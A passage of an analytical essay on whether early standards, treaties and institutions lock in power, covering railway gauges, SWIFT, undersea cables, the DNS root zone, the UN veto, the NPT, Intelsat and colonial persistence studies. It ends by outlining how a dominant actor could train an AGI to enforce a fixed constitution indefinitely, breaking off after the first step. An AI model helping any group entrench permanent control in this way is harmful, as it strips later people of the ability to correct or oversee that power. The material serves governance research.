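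The largest single conversion took place in the South on 31 May and 1 June 1886, when work crews moved one rail inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to the standard for trains to pass. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, notes that the railroads were also running a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices.

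The cartel helped railways coordinate their conversion and recover its cost. Suppose two railways run end to end southward from the border of the region, and converting costs each of them 10 units. If only the railway at the border converts, it gains 6, since goods going further south still have to change trains at the junction. If both convert, the border railway gains 20 and the other gains 14. Each will therefore convert only if the other does, and the cartel's meetings gave them a place to arrange this. The cartel also kept prices up. If two rival routes convert and then cut prices until they only cover their running costs, customers get all the savings and neither railway recovers its 10 units.

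Gross used the cartel's own records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On the shorter routes, where changing gauge had been a larger part of the cost, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent as shipments moved from steamships to rail, but on the longest routes it didn't rise. Total shipments grew no faster on the routes where the change mattered most. Among the 36 routes with price records, almost no prices changed in the following year, and the few that did went up slightly.

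The railways mostly kept the gains. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movements. Prices may have fallen or trade grown after 1890, when the records stop. The conversion might also have happened eventually without a cartel, because a few southern lines had already switched on their own.

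The cartel did not last as long as the standard gauge, which North America still uses. Congress banned the cartel's system for sharing out traffic in 1887 and combinations in restraint of trade in 1890, and by 1897 the cartel had dissolved. A group with market power decided when the conversion would happen and who would profit, but this control did not protect the group from Congress.

British coal wagons show how legal rights can keep an outdated standard in use. Coal mines owned many of the small wagons that British railways carried, and regulations required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Puffert cites an estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The small wagons stayed until the government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War. The early arrangement gave the mine owners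 lasting power, but only to block a change, and only until a more powerful government bought them out.

### Payment messages and telegraph cables

When a network sends everything through a few central points, whoever controls those points can watch the traffic or stop it. By contrast, anyone could use a keyboard layout or a railway gauge without asking permission. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out this argument and describes two mechanisms, surveillance and chokepoints. In surveillance, a state with legal authority over a network's hub makes the hub's operator hand over information about everyone who uses it. A chokepoint is a part of the network that others cannot avoid, so a state that controls it can cut them off. Both mechanisms also require laws and agencies that let the state compel the companies involved.

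Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. Banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative in Belgium in 1973. They wanted a common message format to replace telex, and some feared depending on a system owned by one large American bank.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT, a cooperative that stored some of its data in the United States. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later arranged to keep messages sent within Europe out of its American data centre, but in 2010 the European Union signed an agreement that let the Treasury continue requesting data under certain conditions.

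The chokepoint came into use in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under a European Union order that followed heavy American pressure. SWIFT reconnected many of them in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. European governments still supported the agreement, but SWIFT, a Belgian company, again suspended several Iranian banks.

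The 2018 episode counts against the view that an early institution determines who holds power. SWIFT's members had the votes and Belgium had the legal authority, but the United States got its way because international banks need access to dollars. The network still mattered, because without it American officials would have had to monitor and threaten thousands of banks one at a time. The early standard made it much easier for a strong state to use its power, even though that state hadn't led the standard's creation. The case also fails the test of foresight, since there is little sign that bankers designing a message format in 1973 expected it to enforce nuclear policy.

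Several countries have built alternatives to SWIFT, with modest results. Russia and China built their own messaging systems after 2014, but both systems still had far fewer foreign users than SWIFT when the European Union cut several large Russian banks off from it in 2022. France, Germany and Britain created a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

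Britain had a similar position in telegraphy a century earlier. In the early 1890s British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables. They had an early start, plenty of capital and good access to gutta-percha, a tree latex from Southeast Asia used as insulation. During the South African War, which began in 1899, British censors at Aden controlled messages to southern and eastern Africa, including those of other European governments.

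France and Germany responded by building more cables of their own. By 1908 the British share had fallen, though it was still above half. Owning its new lines didn't protect Germany, because they ran through the English Channel. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut them. Germany then had to rely on radio and on cables owned by others, and Britain could often intercept messages sent by either.

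The British navy could protect Britain's cables and reach Germany's, and Britain used its cables to direct the navy. It is therefore hard to say how much of Britain's advantage came from having built the network first. But Germany had fifteen years' warning and one of the world's largest economies, and it still hadn't found a safe alternative to British cables.

### The internet's list of names

The internet has one very central hub that its controller hardly ever used against anybody. The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. At the top of the system is a small file, the root zone, which lists where to find the directories for endings such as .com and .fr. Deleting .fr from that file would gradually make websites ending in .fr unreachable by name for everyone who relied on it.

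The United States had the final say over the root zone file because American researchers, working on government contracts, had created the domain name system. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the engineer who had long looked after it, asked the operators of the main copies of the file to take their data from his computer instead of the official one. Eight agreed. A White House adviser told him to reverse the change, and he did within days. Later that year the government recognised ICANN, a new non-profit in California, to coordinate the system. The Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and approved each change to the root zone.

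The government never removed another country from the list. Its best-known intervention came in 2005, when it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new web address ending for pornography sites. ICANN rejected the proposal in 2007 but approved it in 2011.

One reason for this restraint is that American companies and officials benefited from a single global internet. Another is that the root zone, a public file small enough to copy in seconds, has authority only because network operators choose to use it. If the United States had deleted France's entry, French internet providers could have restored it in their own copy, and other countries would have had good reason to use that copy too. Switching to another root zone was technically easy but pointless for a country acting alone, and an abusive deletion might have been the one event that got many countries to switch together. This is close to Weingast's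 account of rulers who respect limits because a clear breach would unite everyone else against them.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States monitored internet traffic, and foreign governments objected more strongly to its role in overseeing the internet's domain name system. The next year, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up that oversight. Its contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the system, expired on 1 October 2016, after a judge refused a last-minute request by four American states to stop the handover.

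Here the strongest party seems to have given up legal power, although it had rarely used that power and so sacrificed little. The new arrangement was tested in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain and ICANN refused. The test was fairly mild because the request didn't come from the government whose courts have authority over ICANN.

The United States also kept forms of control over the internet that were more useful to it and did not depend on the root zone. An American company, Verisign, still runs the directory for .com, and American courts have ordered it to hand over domain names belonging to foreign businesses. In 2012, prosecutors seized the name of a gambling site that had registered through a Canadian firm. Farrell and Newman emphasise surveillance instead. Much of the world's data passes through American companies, and American law can require those companies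 to disclose it.

### Four kinds of software that act for their users

Actors other than states can also use a hub in this way. In *Agentic AI* (August 2026), Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck compare four older technologies that were supposed to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. For each, they ask who could still challenge the important decisions once the technology had matured, and use the answers to judge the institutions now forming around AI agents.

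Their clearest case is ad blocking. Volunteers maintained public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy a list and change it. Browser add-ons applied the lists. In Google's Chrome, these add-ons originally used an interface that let them examine each request a web page made and cancel unwanted ones. In 2019 Google announced a replacement interface that requires add-ons to submit a limited number of rules in advance, which the browser then applies.

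Google said that replacing Chrome's old add-on interface would improve security and speed. The claim had some basis. The old interface also gave malicious add-ons broad powers, and one analysis found that about 90 percent of the blocking rules in the main list went unused in typical browsing. But Google is also the largest seller of the ads being blocked. Firefox, made by the non-profit Mozilla, kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works there in full. Ad blocking in both browsers relied on the same lists and volunteers, so the difference came from the browser. Developers disagree about how much worse blocking has become in Chrome.

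Spam filtering began in a similar way, with public blocklists that any mail operator could use and any listed sender could dispute. In the mid-2000s spammers started sending mail from huge networks of hijacked home computers. The best way to detect this was to look for patterns across millions of mailboxes, which only the largest email providers could do. Users now see much less spam, but small senders often can't find out why their messages don't arrive, and the main industry forum is closed to most of them. The open protocols for sending email have lasted, and anyone can still set up a mail server, but control over delivery has moved to the companies that receive most of the mail.

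Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck propose three conditions for keeping such decisions open to challenge. Outsiders must be able to see enough to form their own judgment, they need infrastructure the platform doesn't control, and there must be a formal way to contest decisions.

| | Can outsiders see enough? | Do they have independent infrastructure? | Can they formally contest decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
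| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes in Firefox, no longer in Chrome | Yes for the volunteers' lists, no for the industry standard that Chrome enforces |
| Spam filters | Not since filtering came to rely on private data | Yes, but it is no longer enough | Not since closed forums replaced public blocklists |
| Recommender systems | Never | Never | Never |
| Robo-advisors | Partly, because European rules require disclosure | Never | Yes, through regulators |

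Platforms such as YouTube have controlled the data, the ranking software and its goals since they launched, so users never had a working alternative to defend. Robo-advisors started under existing financial rules, which gave critics a way to object. But formal rights had limited effect. European rules from 2018 required firms to document how they assessed a customer's risk tolerance, yet audits then found that firms could give the same customer the same risk label and quite different investments. Firms then exercised their discretion through their questionnaires and default settings. US regulators proposed extending conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

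The third condition explains less than the other two, because decisions with a formal route for challenges are, almost by definition, more open to challenge. The comparison also does not show whether spam filtering had to become centralised to improve. If it did, users may have made a reasonable trade, even though they lost the ability to question later changes.

### Hubs, exits and owners

Three features explain most of the differences between these cases: whether there is a hub others can't avoid, how hard it is to leave, and who controls the hub.

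| | Hub that others can't avoid? | Cost of leaving | Who controls the hub | Power it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | No | High for typists, low for manufacturers | Nobody | None |
| Southern railway gauge | No | Low if everyone moves together | Nobody, though a cartel ran the conversion | Profits while the cartel lasted |
| SWIFT | Yes | High | Member banks, under strong American pressure | Surveillance and exclusion |
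| British cables | On many routes | High and slow | British firms and the navy | Surveillance and exclusion |
| Root zone | Yes, while everyone uses the same file | Low if many leave, high for one alone | The United States until 2016, then ICANN | Little that anyone used |
| Chrome's add-on interface | Only within Chrome | Low, but few people leave | Google | Limits on what add-ons can do |

Typists found it hard to switch from QWERTY, but the layout had no central hub that anyone could control. Whoever controlled the internet's root zone did hold such a hub, but had to behave well enough that users didn't leave together. SWIFT is harder to leave, because a bank needs a link to every bank its customers pay, and most of those banks also need dollars.

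Chrome complicates this, because switching browsers is free and takes a few minutes, but Firefox with uBlock Origin still accounts for only a single-digit share of browsing. Most people keep the browser they have, perhaps because the change is too small to notice. A company can therefore have a good deal of control over users who could easily leave.

The party that controls a hub may also be someone other than its legal owner or founders. American power over SWIFT came from outside the organisation. JVC owned the VHS videocassette format but shared it with several major competitors, and Puffert mentions this as one reason VHS beat Sony's Betamax, which had no major partners. Companies that want a standard to spread often have to give up some control over it first, which reduces the power they gain if it wins.

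### Standards that disappeared

These cases are a poor sample because they are all famous. People write about QWERTY because it survived and about SWIFT because governments used it to put pressure on other countries. Hardly anyone studies an abandoned message format or a hub that nobody thought to exploit. A count based on well-known examples will therefore exaggerate both how often early standards last and how often they give someone power.

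A few studies avoid part of this problem. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory experiments on how often people stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But players in a laboratory don't have to retrain a workforce or replace thousands of miles of track, so the result applies best to choices that people can cheaply reverse.

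Railway gauges are more informative because Puffert also counted the gauges that lost. Of the six in wide use, five lost, including one that covered most of the South for half a century. In his wider survey, Puffert reports that wherever a region has settled on one gauge, that gauge has been one of the earliest. An early start was apparently nearly necessary for winning, but most early gauges still lost.

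Official support did not guarantee that a standard would be widely adopted. In the 1980s, governments in Europe and North America backed a set of network protocols called OSI, which international standards bodies had carefully designed. From 1990, the American government required its agencies to buy OSI-compatible equipment. It dropped the requirement in 1995 because most people connecting computers were already using the internet's protocols.

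## Evidence from treaties, constitutions and colonial institutions

Researchers have counted failed constitutions much more thoroughly than failed technical standards. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) covers more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. Half lasted no more than about nineteen years, and only about a fifth reached fifty. Nineteen years is also the limit Thomas Jefferson suggested for every constitution in 1789, so that no generation could bind the next.

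The constitutions that lasted tended to be detailed and easy to amend, and a wide range of groups had usually helped write them. Ease of amendment may help because a country that can't adjust its constitution may end up throwing it out. The pattern doesn't prove that good drafting makes constitutions last, because a country calm enough to consult widely might have kept any constitution.

A constitution can also be replaced while the people it favoured stay in power, as landowners did in much of Latin America. The Dominican Republic has had more than thirty constitutions, many of which changed little. To learn about power, we therefore have to look at particular rules. A rule only reflects who was strong when it was written unless it makes somebody stronger or makes violations more damaging to those who commit them.

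### The veto in the Security Council

The Charter of the United Nations gives five countries permanent seats on the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise the use of force. Article 27 (United Nations, *Chapter V*) requires nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent members, to support any major decision, so any one of the five can block a decision by voting against it.

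The veto held by the UN Security Council's five permanent members has outlasted the balance of power behind it. The five were the main members of the alliance that won the Second World War, although in 1945 France had only recently emerged from occupation and eight years of war had exhausted China. Britain and France have since lost their empires, and the Soviet Union has broken up. India now has more than twice as many people as the United States, Russia, Britain and France together, but no permanent seat.

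The Security Council veto has lasted mainly because of the rule for amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, two-thirds of all members must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members. A single permanent member could therefore keep the veto even if the other 192 members ratified its abolition.

The Charter can be amended. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* describes how the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965. Of the permanent members, only China had voted for the enlargement in the General Assembly, but all five later ratified it. Dozens of newly independent countries wanted more seats, and the five gave up very little by adding some for two-year terms, since each kept its veto.

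Smaller countries objected to the veto from the start, and in 1945 they won a promise that they would have a chance to review it. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a conference on the Charter, and no permanent member can stop them. But *Reviving Article 109*, by WFM-IGP, a group campaigning for such a conference, acknowledges that any amendments would still need ratification by all five permanent members. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, 81 years have passed without a conference. The right to reopen the talks was of little use to smaller countries because they could not make the five accept the result.

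Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto, and it had done so 21 times by October 2026, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026). News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes* reports a complaint by India's ambassador that vetoes had become more frequent, with 18 between April 2022 and 2024 compared with four in the previous two years. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain much of the increase, so these figures don't show that the debates had no effect, but they do suggest that embarrassment only weakly restrains permanent members when the stakes are high.

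### How China's seat changed hands

The Charter still names the Republic of China as a permanent member. That government lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept the seat for another 22 years. Each autumn the Assembly considered whether to replace it. By 1960 the margin had narrowed to 42 votes against and 34 in favour, with 22 abstentions, according to The China Project's *When the PRC won the ‘China’ seat at the UN* (2020). From 1961 the United States persuaded the Assembly to treat the issue as an "important question", so any change needed a two-thirds majority.

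The higher threshold changed the result only in 1970, when supporters of the Communist government won a simple majority, 51 votes to 49, after failing to win one throughout the 1960s. A simple majority could also remove the threshold, because it decided whether the question was important. On 25 October 1971 the American side lost that vote by 59 to 55, as China Books Review's *The inevitable vote* recounts.

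The Assembly then gave the seat to the People's Republic by 76 votes to 35. American diplomats had hoped to keep both governments in the Assembly. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States* says this became impossible when Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, returned from a secret trip to China and announced that Nixon would visit Beijing. The resolution's wording also mattered. Thant's (1971) *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* quotes a decision to "restore" the rights of the People's Republic. The Assembly was deciding who spoke for China, so nobody had to amend the Charter and no permanent member could use Article 108 to block the change.

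Power therefore determined who held China's permanent seat, but only after a long delay. The seat dated from 1945, and China could easily have failed to get it. The United States had insisted that China be one of the five permanent members, while Winston Churchill thought it absurd to call China a great power. If he had prevailed, the People's Republic would need a Charter amendment to get a veto today, and the United States could block that amendment. India is in this position now, and 17 years of negotiations on reforming the Council have produced nothing concrete.

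For China, then, an early rule did add to later power. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen whom it would help. American officials could predict that a seat would strengthen whoever governed China, but they expected that government to be friendly.

The veto also gives permanent members less power than its long survival suggests, because it can block the Council but not strong countries acting on their own. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments imposed sanctions without the Council. This limit may be one reason strong countries have put up with the rule for so long. If a future body for AI gave its founders similar vetoes, they would probably keep them for decades, but the country with the best AI might act outside it on important matters.

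### The cut-off date for nuclear weapons

The same five countries also have a privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. China met the cut-off with its first test in October 1964, but India did not test a device until May 1974.

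The date merely recorded existing power when the negotiators chose it, since the five already had their weapons and nobody else had tested one. Four other countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they didn't break a promise by arming. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only member to have left and armed itself, although Iraq and Libya pursued weapons secretly while they were members.

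That record may partly reflect which countries joined, since those most determined to build a bomb had good reason to stay out. Many members also had other reasons to go without one. Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American protection. The cut-off's clearest effect may be that it left no respectable way to become the sixth recognised nuclear power. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory, and they could join the treaty only by giving them up. All three did so, partly in return for money and political assurances.

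India's case shows how the rule penalised a country for arming, and how that country got the penalty reduced as it became more powerful. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict its sale, and India had great difficulty buying uranium and reactors for about three decades. By 2008 the United States wanted India as a partner and persuaded the exporters to make an exception. India kept its weapons and got the trade, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

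The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, because several countries without nuclear weapons didn't want to renounce them forever. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, in exchange for promises that included stronger reviews and progress towards disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons thereby lost much of their leverage, because the recognised nuclear powers could now delay disarmament without risking the treaty's expiry.

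In May 2026 a third NPT review conference in a row ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News, in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), reports that the last draft had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. It also cites a count of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian. This is far below the Cold War peak of around 70,000, but most of the reduction followed bargaining and decisions by the two superpowers themselves.

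So far the treaty has survived these failures. Most members would feel less safe if their neighbours could arm freely, and they benefit from their neighbours' promises whether or not the recognised powers keep theirs. The cut-off has made the consequences of a breach more serious for latecomers, while the five countries that met the deadline face almost no penalty under the treaty for keeping their weapons.

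### Intelsat's deadline

The founders of Intelsat, who wanted a single global system of commercial communications satellites, agreed in advance to replace their own rules. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why. In 1964 the United States was so far ahead technically that European countries couldn't credibly threaten to build a rival system. The United States got just over 60 percent of the votes, and the rules for new members kept its share above half. The most important decisions required 12.5 points more than that share, so it also needed some European support. In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected its lead to have shrunk.

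The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for new rules by the start of 1970. But the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for as long as the talks continued.

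The new Intelsat agreement took effect in February 1973, about three years late, but the United States gave up a great deal. The agreement capped its vote at 40 percent, however much it used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, had to hand that role over to Intelsat by 1979.

The voting rules in INTELSAT (1971) went further than the cap. When the board couldn't agree unanimously, it could pass a major decision in either of two ways:

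- at least four governors voted for it, and they held two-thirds of the weighted votes
- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their weights

A country with 40 percent of the votes could block the first route by itself, since the others had only 60 percent. It couldn't block the second route, where seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule the United States even if two allies supported it.

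The United States accepted this because it still needed the other members. It needed them to build or permit ground stations abroad, and each had an equal vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Washington also wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have made that harder. Countries hoping to change the UN Charter had no comparable leverage over the five permanent members of the Security Council. In both cases, the founders had promised a chance to renegotiate, but the promise led to a real transfer of control only where the weaker side could withhold something the stronger side needed.

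The United States used its early control of Intelsat to settle the question it cared about most, which was the type of orbit. The telephone company AT&T had been developing satellites in lower orbits, which suited busy routes between rich countries but required expensive ground stations. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and could serve poorer countries more easily. Intelsat adopted them, and continued to use them after American control ended. This choice had a longer effect than the voting rules, which mostly followed the balance of power as American influence rose and then fell.

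Forethought recommends Intelsat as one possible model for an international project to build AGI, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also draws heavily on Intelsat while trying to avoid locking in major decisions. The comparison depends on whether the leading country expects its lead to shrink or grow. The United States could trade away later influence with little loss in 1964 because it expected to lose much of that influence anyway. A country that expected AI to widen its lead would be giving up something more valuable and would be more tempted to prolong the talks.

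### Antarctica's unused review

The review provision in the Antarctic Treaty has had a less eventful history. By 1959, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to. Under the treaty, no country had to give up a claim, but none could make a new one or strengthen an old one while the treaty was in force. The treaty also banned military bases and weapons tests. From 1991, thirty years after it took effect, any country with voting rights under it could call a conference to review how it was working.

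No country has called a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, though members have been able to since 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed that year and China has since become far stronger, but China has built research stations under the treaty and hasn't made a territorial claim. In 1991 the members tightened the rules by agreeing to ban mining. The ban has no expiry date, but countries can ask for a review of it from 2048.

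The Antarctic Treaty's rules have survived a large change in which countries are powerful, but countries have had little reason to break them. The continent is remote and mostly under ice, and no one has shown that mining there would be profitable. The treaty does discourage breaches somewhat, because a country that made a new territorial claim would revive everyone else's and might lose access to shared research. We don't know whether that would deter a country that found something very valuable there.

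### The limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited something its members badly wanted. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships:

| Country | Battleship limit (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
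| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure. American codebreakers read Japanese diplomats' telegrams and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent, so the American negotiators held out for that. Power certainly influenced the result, but so did the Americans' secret knowledge of what Japan would accept.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht uses this treaty to argue that agreements come only when political incentives shift. The arms race continued for years after the First World War, though everyone could see it was wasteful. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht expects the same of AI, because the United States doesn't need much from other countries on AI regulation and governments disagree about how important the technology is. A government that changes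 its mind will want to reopen whatever its officials have negotiated. He therefore recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders can use in a crisis, instead of designing broad institutions in advance.

The treaty's end fits his argument fairly well. Members could leave from the end of 1936 if they gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after its politics had shifted towards the military, which resented the ratio. It lost very little by doing so, because leaving was legal and the treaty imposed no penalty.

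Japan left the treaty although it was weaker than Britain or the United States, whereas realists would expect the strongest member to leave. Unrestricted building favoured the Americans, whose industry was several times larger, so the treaty had arguably protected Japan from a race it couldn't win. A rule that serves a country well may still collapse if that country's leaders no longer believe it does.

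While it lasted, the treaty changed what the navies built. It did not limit the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed to build those until another treaty restricted them in 1930. Members could also convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The United States had agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder to fight near Japan. Congress was reluctant to pay for those bases even after the treaty ended, so the treaty was not the only reason they were weak. Still, a temporary rule that imposed little penalty for a breach had some lasting influence on which countries were strong and where.

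Leicht is persuasive about when governments sign treaties, but less so about the value of signing early. The Antarctic Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both restricted many countries before they could do what the rules forbade. Early agreement was easier in Antarctica because so little was at stake, while countries agreed on nuclear weapons only after several frightening years. AI may go through a similar period, but a crisis that makes an agreement possible may also leave one country far enough ahead to refuse it.

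### New rights and old landowners in the American South

The Union's victory in the American Civil War led to one of the largest transfers of de jure power in history. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and constitutional amendments then gave Black Americans citizenship and Black men the vote. Federal troops enforced some of these changes in the defeated South.

Land in the South was not redistributed after the Civil War. President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed people 40 acres each. Acemoglu and Robinson, who model how an elite can offset a reform, cite the historian Jonathan Wiener's study of planters in five Alabama counties. Of 236 elite families, 101 were still in the landed elite in 1870, compared with 110 of 236 that had kept their place over the decade before the war. Defeat and abolition hardly increased a planter family's chance of dropping out of the elite.

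Planters used the land to regain control of the workers. In 1865 Alabama passed a law against vagrancy and another against "enticing" a worker away from an employer. These laws made it hard for freed people to leave or to bargain for higher wages. The Ku Klux Klan used violence for the same purpose. After the federal government withdrew its troops in 1877, people who violated the new rights faced far fewer consequences. Southern states then used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black citizens, and many poor white ones, from voting.

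Abolition lasted, and the economic historian Gavin Wright argues that it changed the planters from lords of labour into landlords. But the Southern economy still relied on low-paid workers with little schooling. Average income in the South fell from about 70 percent of the national figure before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

The system began to collapse when planters needed it less. Black workers left in large numbers, and farmers started using mechanical cotton pickers, which were harvesting half the crop in the main cotton states by the end of the 1950s. The civil rights movement made the remaining repression harder to sustain, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

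Congress wrote the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which had banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870. The amendment had done very little for Black Southerners for most of a century, but it was still in the Constitution when a coalition became strong enough to use it. Reformers therefore didn't need three-quarters of the states to ratify a new amendment. This suggests that even an ignored rule can make a later change easier.

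### Statistical studies of colonial rule

Individual cases can't show how often early institutions have effects that last for centuries. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to address this in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), using data on 64 former colonies. Countries with secure property rights are richer, but that doesn't prove the property rights made them richer, since rich countries can also afford better courts. The three economists therefore needed a factor that had influenced early institutions but affected income today only through institutions.

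They chose the death rates of European settlers, soldiers and others in the colonies. Their reasoning has several steps:

1. Where diseases such as malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, few Europeans settled.
2. Colonisers then set up institutions for extracting wealth. Where Europeans did settle, they demanded protection for their own property.
3. These institutions survived independence and still affect income.

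The main estimate in "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" is that one more point on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation multiplies income per person by about 2.5. If that is right, the early rules persisted after the empires that made them had ended.

Critics disputed both the reasoning and the data. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser and colleagues (2004) pointed out that European settlers also brought their education and skills, so the death rates can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of schooling. In a comment on the original paper, Albouy (2012) found that 36 of the 64 countries had been given another country's death rate, and that some figures came from soldiers on campaign while others came from soldiers in barracks, who died less often. With corrections, the relationship became too weak to support the conclusion. Acemoglu,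 Johnson and Robinson replied that their result holds if extreme death rates are capped, and economists still disagree.

Kelly (2019) raised a more general problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Places near each other tend to be alike in both their history and their present condition, for many reasons. Suppose a study covers 1,000 villages in 20 valleys, and villages in the same valley are nearly identical. The study has about 20 independent observations, but ordinary statistical methods treat it as having 1,000. This makes the result look about seven times as precise as it is, because precision grows with the square root of the number of observations (√(1,000/20) ≈ 7).

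Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers that, like the real data, were similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. Early institutions may still have had the effects these studies describe, but the published levels of statistical confidence are often far too high.

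One way to reduce the problem is to compare close neighbours that lived under different rules, as Dell (2010) did in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government forced Indigenous communities in part of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell studied a stretch of the boundary where the land and the people had been similar on both sides. If living standards differ sharply across the old boundary today, the forced labour is a likely cause.

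She found that households just inside it consume about 25 percent less than those just outside, and that stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common inside. This comparison is much more convincing than one between whole countries, but it concerns a single boundary, and neighbouring districts still share influences that can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

Her explanation is that the Spanish government discouraged large private estates inside the boundary because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, estates grew, and their owners had secure property and enough influence to obtain roads. Those roads helped people nearby sell their crops long after the forced labour ended, while more of the people inside the boundary remained subsistence farmers.

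The comparison in Peru is between large estates and peasants who had neither secure title to their land nor anyone influential to lobby for them. It doesn't show that large estates were better than small farms with firm property rights, so it need not contradict the evidence from the American South, where powerful landowners kept the region poor. In both places, early control of land mattered for longer than the labour laws that accompanied it.

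The Peruvian case passes two of the three tests for an early choice that shapes later power. The boundary could have run elsewhere, at least along the stretch that Dell studied, and its effects outlasted Spanish rule. The case is much weaker on the third test, foresight, because Spanish officials wanted silver and nothing suggests that they considered who would be able to ask for roads two centuries after independence.

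## Would advanced AI make early arrangements permanent or void?

The arrangements in the historical cases all depended on people to keep them going. Planters needed workers, SWIFT needed banks, and treaties needed officials, who eventually retired and were replaced by people with their own views. Advanced AI could take over most of this work. Some researchers conclude that rules could then last almost indefinitely, because the AI enforcing them would never need a successor or change its goals. Others conclude that existing rules would lose their force, because whoever controlled such AI could ignore the people who used to make the rules hard to break.

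### An AI that enforces a constitution

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, first argues that AGI could improve an institution's memory. A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about cases its drafters never imagined, whereas an institution with AGI could store an entire mind and ask it what to do. Error correction would keep the stored mind intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

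MacAskill's version, in his essay for Forethought, imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to fix a constitution for good. It could do this in four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
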